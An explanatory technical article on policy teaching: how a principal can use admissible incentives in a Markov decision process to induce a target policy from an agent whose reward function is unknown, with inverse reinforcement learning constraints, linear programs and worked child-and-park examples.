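# Teaching a desired policy to an agent whose reward function is unknown

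## The problem and its assumptions

Policy teaching is the problem of getting a decision maker to behave in a chosen way by offering it rewards, when the party offering them cannot give orders and does not know what the decision maker wants. Haoqi Zhang, David Parkes and Yiling Chen, computer scientists then at Harvard, worked out the theory between 2007 and 2009. It draws on economists' long-standing work on how to pay people to do things, and on artificial intelligence methods for inferring an agent's aims from its actions.

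In the stock example, a child walking home from school goes to the park and stays there. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. They cannot dictate the route, but they can offer more television time or money for a snack on the way. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) models the walk as a four-by-four grid, with the school in one corner, home in the opposite corner, the park on the top edge and road everywhere else. At each step the child moves one square or stays put. The child enjoys the park, dislikes the road, may enjoy getting home, and cares more about immediate rewards than later ones. The size of the offer needed depends on how much the child likes the park, which the parents do not know.

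Companies face the same difficulty with their customers. *Computational Environment Design* (Zhang, 2012) gives the example of an advertising network that wants a publisher to lay out its website differently and can offer a share of the revenue in return.

The principal is the party that offers incentives (called the "interested party" in the original papers), the agent is the decision maker, and the target policy is the behaviour the principal wants. The principal works by trial and error. It guesses what the agent values, offers incentives that would induce the target policy if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. If the agent does something else, the guess was wrong, and the agent's response usually rules out many other guesses too. The principal then picks a new guess from those that remain.

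The idea goes back to Zhang's 2007 undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *Policy Teaching through Reward Function Learning*. Zhang and Parkes followed it with two papers in 2008. In the one with the child and the park, the principal wants whichever affordable policy is worth most to it. They proved that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. With only 20 states and 5 actions, there are already about 95 trillion policies to choose among. The other paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, fixed the target policy in advance, which reduces finding incentives for an agent with known rewards to a linear program that standard software solves quickly. A 2009 paper by Zhang, Parkes and Chen, with the same title as the thesis, kept the fixed target and extended the method to partial observations and strategic agents. *A General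 Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) widened the idea from payments to any limited change in an agent's surroundings, such as a new page layout or an obstacle in a robot's path.

### The agent's decision problem

The agent faces a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a decision that unfolds over many steps. The process has a finite set S of states (for the child, the squares of the grid) and a finite set A of actions. A transition function P gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on anything that happened earlier. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The process has no final step.

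A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action π(s) in every state. Its value from state s is the expected sum of discounted rewards the agent collects by following it:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A second quantity, the Q value, measures what happens if the agent takes some action a now and goes back to π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′)

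A policy is optimal if in every state the action it prescribes has the highest Q value available there.

Suppose, for example, that the child is already at the park and can either stay or leave by a road that leads only home. Each step at the park is worth 1, the road is worth −0.5, and arriving home is worth 2, with no rewards after that. Let γ be 0.7. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33, while leaving is worth 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 2, or 1.63, so the child stays.

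### What the principal may offer

An incentive Δ adds a reward Δ(s) to each state, and the agent solves the same decision problem with R + Δ in place of R. In the example, the parents could promise the child a reward for arriving home. The child will prefer leaving to staying only if that reward is worth more than about 3.48 to the child.

Now suppose that the park is worth only 0.5 a step. The child still stays (1.67 against 1.13), but a promise worth 1.10 is now enough. The parents see the same behaviour in both cases, so they cannot tell from it which value the child places on the park.

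The principal cannot offer just anything. Zhang and Parkes call an incentive admissible if it meets two conditions, a budget and a ban on punishments. Write π_T for the target policy and C(s) for the expected discounted total that the principal pays out, starting from state s, to an agent that follows π_T:

C(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s, π_T(s), s′) C(s′)

The budget condition is C(start) ≤ D_max, where D_max is the most the principal will spend from the start state. Requiring Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state rules out punishments, so the parents may make home more attractive but may not make the park less so. The paper with the walking child, and later Zhang's dissertation, also cap the incentive in any single state at Δ_max. All these conditions are linear in Δ, which keeps the later computations manageable.

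The incentive budget can determine whether teaching is possible. With D_max = 1, the parents can get a child who values the park at 0.5 to come home, because the promised incentive, discounted over two steps, is about 0.54. A child who values the park at 1 would require 1.70, so no admissible incentive would work.

The budget counts only what an agent would collect by following the target policy, so an agent that responds to an offer with a different policy may collect more than D_max. In these papers the principal mainly wants to reach the target in few rounds, and what it gives out on failed offers is not counted.

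### What the principal knows

The principal knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and it sees the agent's policy. The only thing it doesn't know is the reward function R. Zhang and Parkes point out that standard principal-agent theory in economics mostly assumes the reverse, where the firm roughly knows what the employee wants but cannot see what the employee does.

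Both 2008 papers assume without argument that γ is known. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because how patient someone is seems just as private as what they enjoy, and it matters just as much to the size of the offer. If the first child above had a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the promise at home would have to exceed 9.67 instead of 3.48, since a patient child puts far more weight on future steps at the park.

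The principal must find an admissible incentive under which the agent strictly prefers the target policy to every other policy, or show that none exists. The preference must be strict because an agent with two equally good policies might choose the wrong one. The principal does not have to find the cheapest incentive or learn R. It can stop once the agent follows the target policy, even if its guess about the reward was badly off.

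### Seven assumptions

The workshop paper of 2008, *Enabling Environment Design*, lists seven assumptions.

1. The states and actions are finite in number. The principal can therefore write the agent's whole problem in vectors and matrices.
2. The reward in every state lies between −R_max and R_max. This gives the search a region of finite size to start from.
3. The agent can compute an optimal policy. Whatever it does is then evidence of what it values, never of a blunder.
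4. The principal observes the agent's policy. That means the action in every state, including states the agent hardly ever reaches.
5. Payments add to the agent's own reward, state by state, so that it plans for R + Δ (economists call such preferences quasilinear). The principal knows exactly how far an offer has shifted the agent's reward, though not where the reward started.
6. The agent's reward function persists. What the principal learned in the first round still holds in the tenth.
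7. The agent is myopically rational. It responds to the offer in front of it and ignores the effect of its response on later offers.

Zhang and Parkes regard the planning assumption as fundamental but interpret it loosely. The agent can take time to adjust and need not understand its own preferences, as long as it ends up behaving as an optimal planner would. They concede that the assumptions of optimal planning, a stable reward and myopia are all hard to satisfy, but hold that mild violations do no serious damage. They give no argument for this in the case of planning and stability, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the method permanently discards any reward function that a response contradicts. For myopia, they show that a simple teaching rule still works on an agent that looks ahead, if the agent is patient enough and the target is attainable within the limits on incentives.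 A principal that sees only samples of the agent's actions can still use them to approximate the reward.

The paper does not discuss the additivity assumption, though much of its analysis depends on it. The assumption excludes a child who wants to go to the park more once someone pays them to stay away, and a child who tires of television after the first hour.

In the dissertation, Zhang defends the assumption of myopia for the web in particular. A large site has many users, most of them use it as they please without wondering how it might change, and no single user's behaviour is likely to affect the next redesign. This is plausible for a large site, but it does not apply to the parents, whose next offer depends only on one child's behaviour. A child could work that out quite quickly.

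Recent work on learning an agent's preferences through incentives drops some of these conditions. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), the agent plans ahead, and the principal knows neither the agent's reward function nor its discount factor. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) allows continuous actions and noisy measurements. Unlike the Harvard papers, that paper and *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) measure success by regret, the total loss over all rounds compared with acting on full knowledge from the start. Regret includes the losses from failed offers.

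### Why not ask the agent?

The obvious alternative is to ask the agent about its reward function. Researchers had used direct questions successfully in combinatorial auctions, where bidders compete for bundles of goods, and in user interface design. Zhang and Parkes thought that questions would work poorly here for several reasons, some stronger than others.

One reason not to ask the agent about its preferences directly is that the questions are hard to answer. The states are interdependent, so an agent can't easily put a number on one in isolation. Comparing whole policies is no easier, because there are so many and the agent has never thought about most of them. A second reason, from the paper with the walking child, is that a principal with no power to impose actions has little reason to expect that it can make the agent sit through a long and tedious interview. This objection is hard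 to overcome. Zhang's dissertation adds that on the web such questions interrupt what users came to do and may make them doubt the company's motives. The workshop paper also objects that asking doesn't fit the indirect spirit of the approach, but this is more a statement of taste than an argument.

The list does not include lying. A child asked how large a reward it would take to come straight home has every reason to exaggerate. But a child who plans ahead can also mislead through behaviour, by staying in the park until the offer improves. The myopia assumption rules this out, and without it, observing the child is no more reliable than asking.

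### Watching and intervening

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied the idea to Markov decision processes as inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. These reward functions are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Zhang and Parkes use those inequalities throughout, but they object that the earlier techniques are passive, because the observer draws conclusions from behaviour in a fixed environment and never changes the environment to see how the agent would respond.

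Passive observation is enough for some purposes. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng extracted a reward function from a human expert's behaviour and used it to run a machine. Almost any reward function that fits the expert's behaviour will work for this, because the engineers decide what the machine maximises. In policy teaching, however, the principal has to add payments to a reward that the agent already has, and those payments must be the right size. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a seller who has learned the pattern of a car buyer's preferences but not how strong they are. The seller could easily offer a five-dollar discount and be surprised when it fails.

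The principal can learn about the agent's reward even from an offer that fails. If the parents promise a treat worth 2 and the child stays at the park, they can rule out that the child values the park at 0.5 a step, because such a child would have left. Passive observation of the original walk could never have distinguished the two reward functions. The principal can also choose offers based on what a refusal would reveal, which is why Zhang and Parkes call the approach active, indirect elicitation. The principal need not continue until only one reward function remains. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012), a later paper on a related problem, likewise distinguishes its aim from that of inverse reinforcement learning, because a principal that wants to change behaviour at low cost may never need to identify the agent's reward in full.

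## What an observed policy reveals about the reward

Before the principal offers anything, its only evidence about the agent's reward is the policy the agent follows on its own. That policy rules out every reward function under which the agent could do better by acting differently. The remaining reward functions are those that satisfy the inequalities in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Zhang and Parkes call these inequalities the IRL constraints.

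### From behaviour to inequalities

Since there are finitely many states, the principal can write the reward function as a column of numbers R, one for each state, and do the same with the values V. The transition probabilities for an action a form a square matrix P_a, whose row for state s lists the chances of moving from s to each state. The matrix P_π takes each of its rows from the action that π prescribes in that state. The equation for the value of a policy then becomes

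V = R + γP_π V

Collecting the V terms on one side gives (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hence

V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) R

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for s and s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with a visit after t steps weighted by γᵗ. The value of a state is therefore a weighted sum of rewards whose weights do not depend on R.

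Now suppose that the agent, in state s, takes some other action a once and then goes back to π. It collects R(s) either way, so the only difference is where it goes next. The change does not pay if the expected value of the next state is at least as high under π(s) as under a, that is, if row s of P_π V is at least as large as row s of P_a V. Imposing this in every state and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

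(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

where the inequality must hold in every row.

The condition covers only single changes of action, but that is enough to show that π is optimal. Suppose a plan departs from π several times. After the last departure the agent follows π, so that departure is a single change, and the agent loses nothing by undoing it. The same argument then removes each earlier departure in turn. A plan that never returns to π does no better, because discounting makes sufficiently late rewards negligible. The policy is therefore optimal if and only if the inequalities hold. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) states the theorem in this form.

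Each action contributes one inequality per state, but the row for the action that π already prescribes in that state is all zeros. *Multiagent Policy Teaching* (Dufton and Larson, 2009) drops these rows, which leaves at most |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities. With 20 states and 5 actions, at most 80 inequalities replace a comparison of π with about 95 trillion policies.

The child at the park produces just one inequality, because the park is the only place with a choice. There are four states: the park, the road, home, and the evening that follows. Staying at the park forever is worth R(park)/0.3. Being on the road is worth R(road) + 0.7 R(home) + 0.49 R(evening)/0.3. The child stays if the park is worth at least as much, or

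3.33 R(park) − R(road) − 0.7 R(home) − 1.63 R(evening) ≥ 0

If the rewards are −0.5 for the road, 2 for home and 0 for the evening, the left side is 2.43 for a child who values the park at 1 and 0.77 for a child who values it at 0.5. Both reward functions satisfy the condition, as they should, since both children stay.

### The shape of the consistent set

A reward function can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per state. The reward functions that satisfy one of the inequalities fill a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. These half-spaces intersect in a cone, which contains the whole ray from the origin through any of its points. The assumption that no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value cuts the cone down to a convex polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces. This polytope is the consistent set before the first offer.

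"Convex" means that the average of any two reward functions in the set is in the set too. If the parents think the park might be worth 0.5 or 1, they can't exclude 0.75. A computer can search a convex set easily, even when it has a hundred dimensions.

### What one policy leaves open

The cone shape implies that the principal cannot learn the scale of the reward from the first policy. If R satisfies the inequalities, so does R multiplied by any positive number, because the multiplication does not change the sign of the left side.

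Adding the same constant to every state's reward makes no difference either. It raises the value of every state by the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. In the child's inequality, the four coefficients sum to zero, so the constant drops out. This holds because the process never ends. If the agent could finish the task early, a bonus for every step would give it a reason to delay.

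The zero reward function also fits every policy, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), call this solution degenerate and of no practical use, but the inequalities alone do not exclude it.

Beyond these algebraic freedoms, different rewards can explain the same policy. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid with walls that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. To tell these apart, the observer has to move the walls. In their example, the agent then prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and limits how much less it can be worth than x.

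Watching the same behaviour for longer would not have identified the reward function. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that many reward functions fit a policy even when it is known exactly. The ambiguity grows if rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how to construct every reward function that fits. For any choice of a value for each state at each step and a non-negative penalty for each action the expert avoids, some reward function that fits the expert's policy has exactly those values and penalties.

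### Why scale matters to the principal

The ambiguity does little harm in imitation, since doubling a machine's rewards does not change its behavior. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) did not need to find the right reward function. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals nearly match the expert's. If the totals match closely, the two policies are worth nearly the same under every choice of weights within a fixed size limit, including the expert's own weights, which the algorithm may never find.

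Researchers who want a single reward function often fix its scale by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for instance, considers only rewards that are non-negative and sum to one. Amin and Singh rescale every non-constant reward function to run from 0 to 1, and regard differences of scale as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Scale is superficial for an observer who can only move walls, because doubling an agent's rewards doesn't change its path through any maze.

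The scale of the reward matters once the observer offers money. The agent then plans for R + Δ, and doubling R does not double the offer Δ. A child whose rewards are all twice those of the first child behaves identically on the walk home, but needs a promise of more than 6.95 instead of 3.48. The car seller with the five-dollar discount has the same problem. Adding the same constant to every state's reward, however, does not change how the agent responds to any offer. Amin, Jiang and Singh proved in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that such constants are the only differences the observer cannot detect if it can add any known rewards and also choose the environment.

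The uncertainty about scale can be very large. If the parents of a child who stays at the park know only that every reward lies between −10 and 10, the promise needed at home to get the child to leave could be anything from barely above zero to about 95.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing the most plausible reward function in the set. For each state, the rule takes the gap in value between the observed action and the best alternative. It adds up these gaps, subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the rewards, and picks the reward function with the highest score within the cap R_max. Doubling a reward function doubles both the gaps and the penalty, and therefore the score, so the rule must select either zero or a reward function as large as the cap permits. The scale of the selected function comes from the observer's own assumption and contains no information about the agent.

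Only the agent's response to an incentive Δ provides information about the scale of R. The inequalities implied by the observed policy then apply to R + Δ, so their boundaries no longer have to pass through the origin, and multiplying R by a constant can move it across a boundary.

### Ties and the strictness margin

The inequalities allow equality, so they also admit reward functions under which the agent is indifferent between the observed action and another. The principal must accept such reward functions when it draws conclusions from behaviour, because the agent may have been indifferent. But an offer must make the desired policy strictly better for the agent than any alternative, since an agent that is indifferent might not choose it. In their general treatment of environment design, Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule unknown to the principal, and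 they plan for the worst case.

The target policy is the agent's only optimal policy if every inequality for it holds strictly. Simply replacing "≥" by ">" would cause a technical problem, however, because there would be no cheapest offer. For the first child, a promise of 3.48 at home is enough, 3.477 is also enough, and the parents could keep shaving off smaller and smaller amounts without ever reaching a best answer. Zhang and Parkes therefore choose a small positive number ε, the strictness margin, and require the left side of each inequality to be at least ε. (In the workshop paper ε applies to the value of the next state before discounting. In the paper with the walking child it applies to the difference in Q values, which is smaller by a factor γ.)

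Some policies cannot meet any margin. Zhang and Parkes give the example of an agent with two states and two actions, stay and move, whose target policy is to stay in both states. Staying forever in state s is worth R(s)/(1 − γ), so the agent will stay in the first state only if R(1) ≥ R(2), and in the second only if R(2) ≥ R(1). The two rewards must therefore be equal, which makes the agent indifferent between staying and moving. Payments attached to states cannot make staying strictly better in both, because making one state more attractive gives the agent a reason to leave the other.

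If the principal can attach payments to actions, it can get the agent to stay wherever it is by paying it for staying and nothing for moving. Zhang and Parkes note that if rewards can depend on both state and action, any given policy is strictly optimal under some reward function, and that their results carry over to this case. In practice, the principal must be able to observe and pay for the agent's actions as well as its state.

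Komanduru and Honorio describe the same obstacle geometrically. They treat the coefficients of each inequality as a point and take the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If the origin lies outside the hull, some reward function makes the policy strictly optimal. If it lies on the boundary, as it does for the agent that stays in both states, every reward function that fits involves a tie. They also list a case where the origin lies in the interior and only the zero reward function fits. This cannot happen with rewards on states, because every constant reward function then fits every policy.

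Komanduru and Honorio's analysis also suggests a use for the margin when an observer has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Zhang and Parkes did not need this because they assume that the principal knows the probabilities exactly. Let β be a margin that some reward function achieves when the absolute values of its rewards sum to one. Komanduru and Honorio proved that their method finds a reward function that also fits under the true probabilities, provided that no coefficient in the inequalities is off by more than β/2. The number of observations that guarantees this accuracy grows with 1/β², so a barely optimal policy requires a lot of data. At a tie, β is zero and no finite number of observations is enough.

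### The cheapest incentive for a known reward

If the principal knew R, it could compute the best offer directly. Zhang and Parkes write this as a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. With P_T for the transition matrix of the target policy, the program is:

minimise C(start) over all incentives Δ, subject to

(P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)^(-1)(R + Δ) ≥ ε in every state, for every action other than the target action

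Δ(s) ≥ 0 in every state, and C(start) ≤ D_max

The principal has chosen the target policy in advance, so P_T is a matrix of known numbers and the constraints are linear in Δ. If the principal also had to choose the policy, the matrix would vary with the choice, which is why the version with the walking child is much harder. Zhang and colleagues identify the program as a case of inverse optimisation, the search for the smallest change to an objective that makes a given decision optimal.

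For the first child and a margin of 0.1, the cheapest payment to promise at home is about 3.95, which costs 1.94 after discounting over two steps. A payment of about 2.77 for being on the road costs the same, because in this small example the road leads only home. On the full grid, the child can stand still on the road, so a payment there might teach the child to loiter, and the inequalities for the road squares would have to rule that out.

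Requiring a margin can rule out offers that would work. With a budget of 1.8 and a margin of 0.1, the program has no solution, although a promise of 3.5, at a cost of about 1.72, would bring the child home. If the program is infeasible, then, the principal knows only that it cannot teach the target policy with that margin. It can try again with a smaller margin ε, but then a slight error about the child's rewards could make the offer fail.

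Dufton and Larson rearrange the inequalities so that the effect of the incentive stands alone on the left. Writing F_a for (P_T − P_a)(I − γP_T)^(-1), they become

F_a Δ ≥ ε − F_a R

The right side is the shortfall that the incentive has to make up. Dufton and Larson use this form to teach several agents with one common incentive, such as a change to a website that all visitors see. The agents differ only in R, so their inequalities have the same left side, and the principal needs to keep only the inequality with the largest shortfall for each state and action. The size of the program therefore doesn't depend on the number of agents.

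The same method would work for a single agent with an unknown reward if the principal had an unlimited budget. The principal could compute the largest shortfall that any reward function in the consistent set might produce and pay enough to cover it. In the example, a promise of slightly more than 95 would bring home every child whose rewards lie between −10 and 10. A principal with a limited budget has to learn more about the agent first. It substitutes a guess for R, finds any admissible incentive that satisfies the inequalities, even if it isn't the cheapest, and offers it to the agent.

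## How the repeated offers work

In their workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes arrange the guesses and offers in a loop that ends when the agent follows the target policy or when no guess is left.

### The loop

The principal keeps a list of constraints on two unknowns, the agent's reward function R and an incentive Δ. Before the first offer, the list contains three kinds of constraint:

- R satisfies the IRL constraints for the policy the agent follows on its own, and no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value.
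- R + Δ satisfies the inequalities for the target policy with the strictness margin ε.
- Δ is admissible.

The principal then repeats four steps.

1. Find a reward function R̂ and an incentive Δ̂ that satisfy every constraint on the list. If there are none, stop and report FAILURE.
2. Offer Δ̂ and observe the agent's policy π′.
3. If π′ is the target policy, stop and keep the offer in place.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint that π′ is optimal for R + Δ̂, and go back to step 1.

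The constraint in step 4 consists of the IRL constraints for π′, with R + Δ̂ in place of R. The principal has already offered Δ̂, so Δ̂ is a column of known numbers and only R is unknown. In the next round the principal looks for a new incentive but keeps every old offer, and the agent's response to it, on the list.

Step 1 finds the guess and the offer together, so the principal guesses only reward functions for which it also has an offer that would work. These are the candidates: the reward functions that fit everything the agent has done and for which some admissible incentive would teach the target policy with the required margin. The principal can ignore the rest of the consistent set because it could not guarantee success with an agent that had one of those reward functions.

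All the constraints are linear in R and Δ, so step 1 is a linear program. The candidates also form a convex set, which means that if two pairs of reward function and incentive satisfy the constraints, their average does too.

With 20 states and 5 actions, the response to each failed offer adds as many as 80 inequalities, though many may be redundant. Zhang and Parkes point out that the answer to a direct question typically adds one. The algorithm works with any rule for choosing among the candidates, but some rules need far fewer rounds than others.

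The test in step 3 compares the two policies in every state, so an agent that does exactly what the principal wants along its usual route still fails if it would act differently from the target policy on a square it never visits. In their 2009 paper on the fixed target, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to partial target policies, which prescribe an action only in some states.

### A child with two places to be

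Suppose there are only two places, home and the park, and in each the child can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, the strictness margin is 0.1 (measured in Q values), no reward exceeds 4 in absolute value, and the budget is 6. The child starts at the park. Without an offer, it stays there, and it would go back there from home. The parents want it to go home and stay there.

Only the difference x = R(park) − R(home) matters. A child that follows the target policy will be at home from the next step onwards, wherever it is now. Being at home now instead of at the park therefore changes its total by one step's reward, which is the payment at home minus x. Since an action only affects where the child is one step later, the advantage of the target action in Q values is half of this, or 0.5 × (payment − x). It has to be at least 0.1, so a child with difference x needs a payment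 of x + 0.2 at home. (Paying at the park as well would only work against the target.)

The child reaches home after one step and collects the payment at every step after that. The discounted cost is the payment times (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …). This sum is 1, so the discounted cost equals the payment. The child's original behaviour shows that x is at least 0, and the limit on rewards means that x is at most 8, so the consistent set runs from 0 to 8. The parents' budget of 6 limits the candidates to guesses from 0 to 5.8.

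In this example, the parents always guess the midpoint of the candidates and offer the smallest payment that meets the margin. They first guess 2.9 and offer 3.1. If the child stays at the park, it values the park at least as much as home plus the payment, so x is at least 3.1. The table shows this process for two children, one with x = 5 and one with x = 7.

| Round | Candidates for x | Guess | Payment offered | Child with x = 5 | Child with x = 7 |
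|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | stays at the park | stays at the park |
| 2 | 3.1 to 5.8 | 4.45 | 4.65 | stays at the park | stays at the park |
| 3 | 4.65 to 5.8 | 5.225 | 5.425 | goes home | stays at the park |
| 4 | 5.425 to 5.8 | 5.6125 | 5.8125 | – | stays at the park |

The child with x = 5 accepts the third offer. The child with x = 7 refuses all four, and the last refusal shows that x is at least 5.8125. No candidate remains, so the parents stop and report FAILURE.

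The parents could have finished sooner by offering the full 6 at once, because the algorithm allows any admissible incentive that works for the guess, not just the cheapest. The child with x = 5 would have accepted, and a refusal by the other child would have ended the search after one round. This shortcut works because the example has only one place to spend the money. Suppose instead that the child faces one temptation on Mondays and another on Tuesdays, and the budget covers a large payment for one day but not both. A child who finds Mondays hard needs a different offer from a child who finds Tuesdays hard, so the parents have to find out which child they have.

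### Why a refusal always removes the guess

The principal chooses the offer Δ̂ so that the target policy is the only optimal policy under R̂ + Δ̂, where R̂ is its current guess at the agent's reward function. If the agent follows some other policy π′, the principal adds a constraint that keeps only the reward functions R for which π′ is optimal under R + Δ̂. This constraint always rules out R̂, and it keeps the agent's true reward function as long as the agent chose π′ as its best response to the offer, as assumed.

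The argument depends on the strictness margin. Suppose the parents guessed 2.9 and offered exactly 2.9, with no margin. A child with x = 5 would stay at the park, and the parents would conclude that x is at least 2.9. But 2.9 still fits, so they could keep guessing it and making the same offer forever.

With the margin, the payment is always 0.2 above the guess, so a refusal rules out the guess and everything less than 0.2 above it. Even if the parents always guessed the lowest remaining candidate, offering 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, a child with x = 5 would go home by the 26th offer. With many states, each refusal similarly removes a small region around the guess. The region does not shrink from round to round, and the space of possible rewards is bounded, so the loop has to end.

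The parents can sometimes learn more from a refusal than from an acceptance. For example, a child with x = 3.1 is indifferent between home and the park when the parents offer 3.1, so it might stay wherever it happens to be. This policy is optimal only if the two places are equally good, so the IRL constraints leave x = 3.1 as the only possibility. The parents' next offer, 3.3, succeeds.

### Stopping without knowing the reward

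When the child with x = 5 goes home, the parents' guess is 5.225. They know that x lies between 4.65 and 5.425, but almost nothing about how much the child enjoys each place separately. They can still stop, because they can see that the child goes home, as they wanted. The agent's reward function doesn't change and the agent doesn't plan around future offers, so the same incentive will keep producing the same policy.

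The algorithm can succeed even when the guess is much worse than this. A child with x = 1 accepts the first offer of 3.1, although a payment of 1.2 would have met the margin. The algorithm then stops, so the parents keep paying more than two and a half times what they need to.

"Teaching" is a slightly misleading word here, because the child still prefers the park and will go back there if the parents withdraw the incentive. The principal has to keep the incentive in place for as long as it wants the behaviour.

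Acceptance also does not show that the agent strictly prefers the target policy. An indifferent child might happen to go home, and the loop would end because a child with a clear preference would behave the same way. The workshop paper defines the problem in terms of a strict preference, which no observation of this kind can confirm. Zhang's dissertation requires only that the principal observe the target policy after an admissible offer.

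### What FAILURE proves

If some admissible incentive would make the agent strictly prefer the target policy by margin ε, then the agent's true reward function, paired with that incentive, satisfies every constraint on the list. The pair satisfies the constraints from past responses because the agent did respond that way, and it satisfies the others by assumption. So if no pair satisfies the list, no such incentive exists. The procedure can return FAILURE before the first offer, for instance when the target is to stay in both places, because payments attached to states can never make that policy strictly optimal.

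FAILURE does not prove that every offer would fail. A child with x = 5.9 refuses the same four offers as the child with x = 7, and the parents give up, even though a payment of 6 is within the budget and would bring this child home. The algorithm never considers this case because the child's preference for going home would be only 0.05 in Q values, half the required margin. The parents can also succeed by luck. A child with x = 5.81 accepts the fourth offer of 5.8125, although no payment within the budget could give it a preference as large as the margin.

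Parents who suspect that the margin was the problem can lower it without starting again. The refusals still show that x is at least 5.8125, whatever margin the parents used to choose the offers. With ε = 0.01, a child needs a payment of only x + 0.02, and the candidates run from 5.8125 to 5.98. Guessing the midpoint leads to an offer of about 5.92, which the child with x = 5.9 accepts.

FAILURE is also only as reliable as the assumptions. Suppose the parents had wrongly assumed that no reward exceeds 2 in absolute value, so that x could be at most 4. With the child whose x is 5, they would offer 2.2, 3.3, 3.85 and 4.125, be refused each time and give up, although 5.2 was well within their budget.

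In this case they could have noticed the mistake. The last refusal shows that x is at least 4.125, but they assumed it is at most 4, so no reward function fits what they have seen. For the child whose x is 7, every value from 5.8125 to 8 still fits, and the child just needs a larger incentive than they can offer. The algorithm reports FAILURE in both cases. A principal can tell them apart by removing the constraints on the target policy and the incentive, then checking whether any R satisfies the remaining constraints. If none does, the limit on rewards was too low or the agent is not behaving as assumed. If some do, the responses are consistent with the assumptions, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

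### When the principal has no fixed target

So far the principal has known which policy it wants. In the paper with the walking child, Zhang and Parkes instead give the principal its own reward function, G, which assigns a number to each state. A policy's value to the principal is the discounted sum of G along the agent's path, and the principal looks for an admissible incentive that induces the most valuable policy it can.

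Suppose the parents value the child's arrival home at 3, each step at the park at −1, and the road at 0, with a discount factor of 0.7. On the four-by-four grid, the park is two steps from school and lies on one of the shortest routes home, which take six steps. If the child goes to the park and stays there, the result is worth −1.63 to the parents. Passing through the park on the way home is worth −0.14, and going straight home without entering the park is worth 0.35. The parents want the child to go straight home, but they do not know whether they can offer enough to bring that about.

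Choosing the best affordable policy is NP-hard even when the principal knows R, because the problem contains the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that a weight limit allows. Zhang and Parkes therefore use a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, a variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent takes that action there and 0 otherwise. Two inequalities tie these variables to the agent's values:

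V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M(1 − X(s, a))

where M is a number at least as large as any possible gap between the two values. If X(s, a) is 1, the last term vanishes and V(s) must equal Q(s, a), which makes a the best action. If X(s, a) is 0, the last term is so large that the second inequality has no effect. The same device keeps track of the principal's value and of the cost of the incentive under whichever policy the program selects. On an ordinary computer of the time, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took four to seven minutes. The program can also subtract payments from the principal's value, by using G − Δ in place of G.

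When R is unknown, the principal again guesses a reward function, makes an offer and observes the response, but a successful offer no longer ends the search. Suppose the parents make an offer expecting the child to come home through the park, and the child does. The response is consistent with their guess, so they can't rule the guess out, but they also can't conclude that this is the best they can do. The child may like the park less than they think and might come straight home for a payment they can afford.

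The algorithm records the best value so far and the incentive that produced it, starting with no incentive and the value of the agent's original policy. In each round, the principal looks for a reward function that fits all past responses and under which some admissible incentive would strictly induce a policy worth at least κ more than the recorded value, where κ is a small positive number. If it finds one, it offers that incentive. If the agent's policy beats the recorded value, the principal updates the record, even if it expected a different policy. When no suitable reward function remains, the principal returns to the recorded incentive. It never has to report FAILURE, because it can always offer no incentive and keep the agent's original policy.

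If the child now comes home through the park and κ = 0.01, the parents next look for a policy worth at least −0.13. They continue until the child comes home without entering the park, or until they have ruled out every reward function under which the incentives they can offer would get the child to do so.

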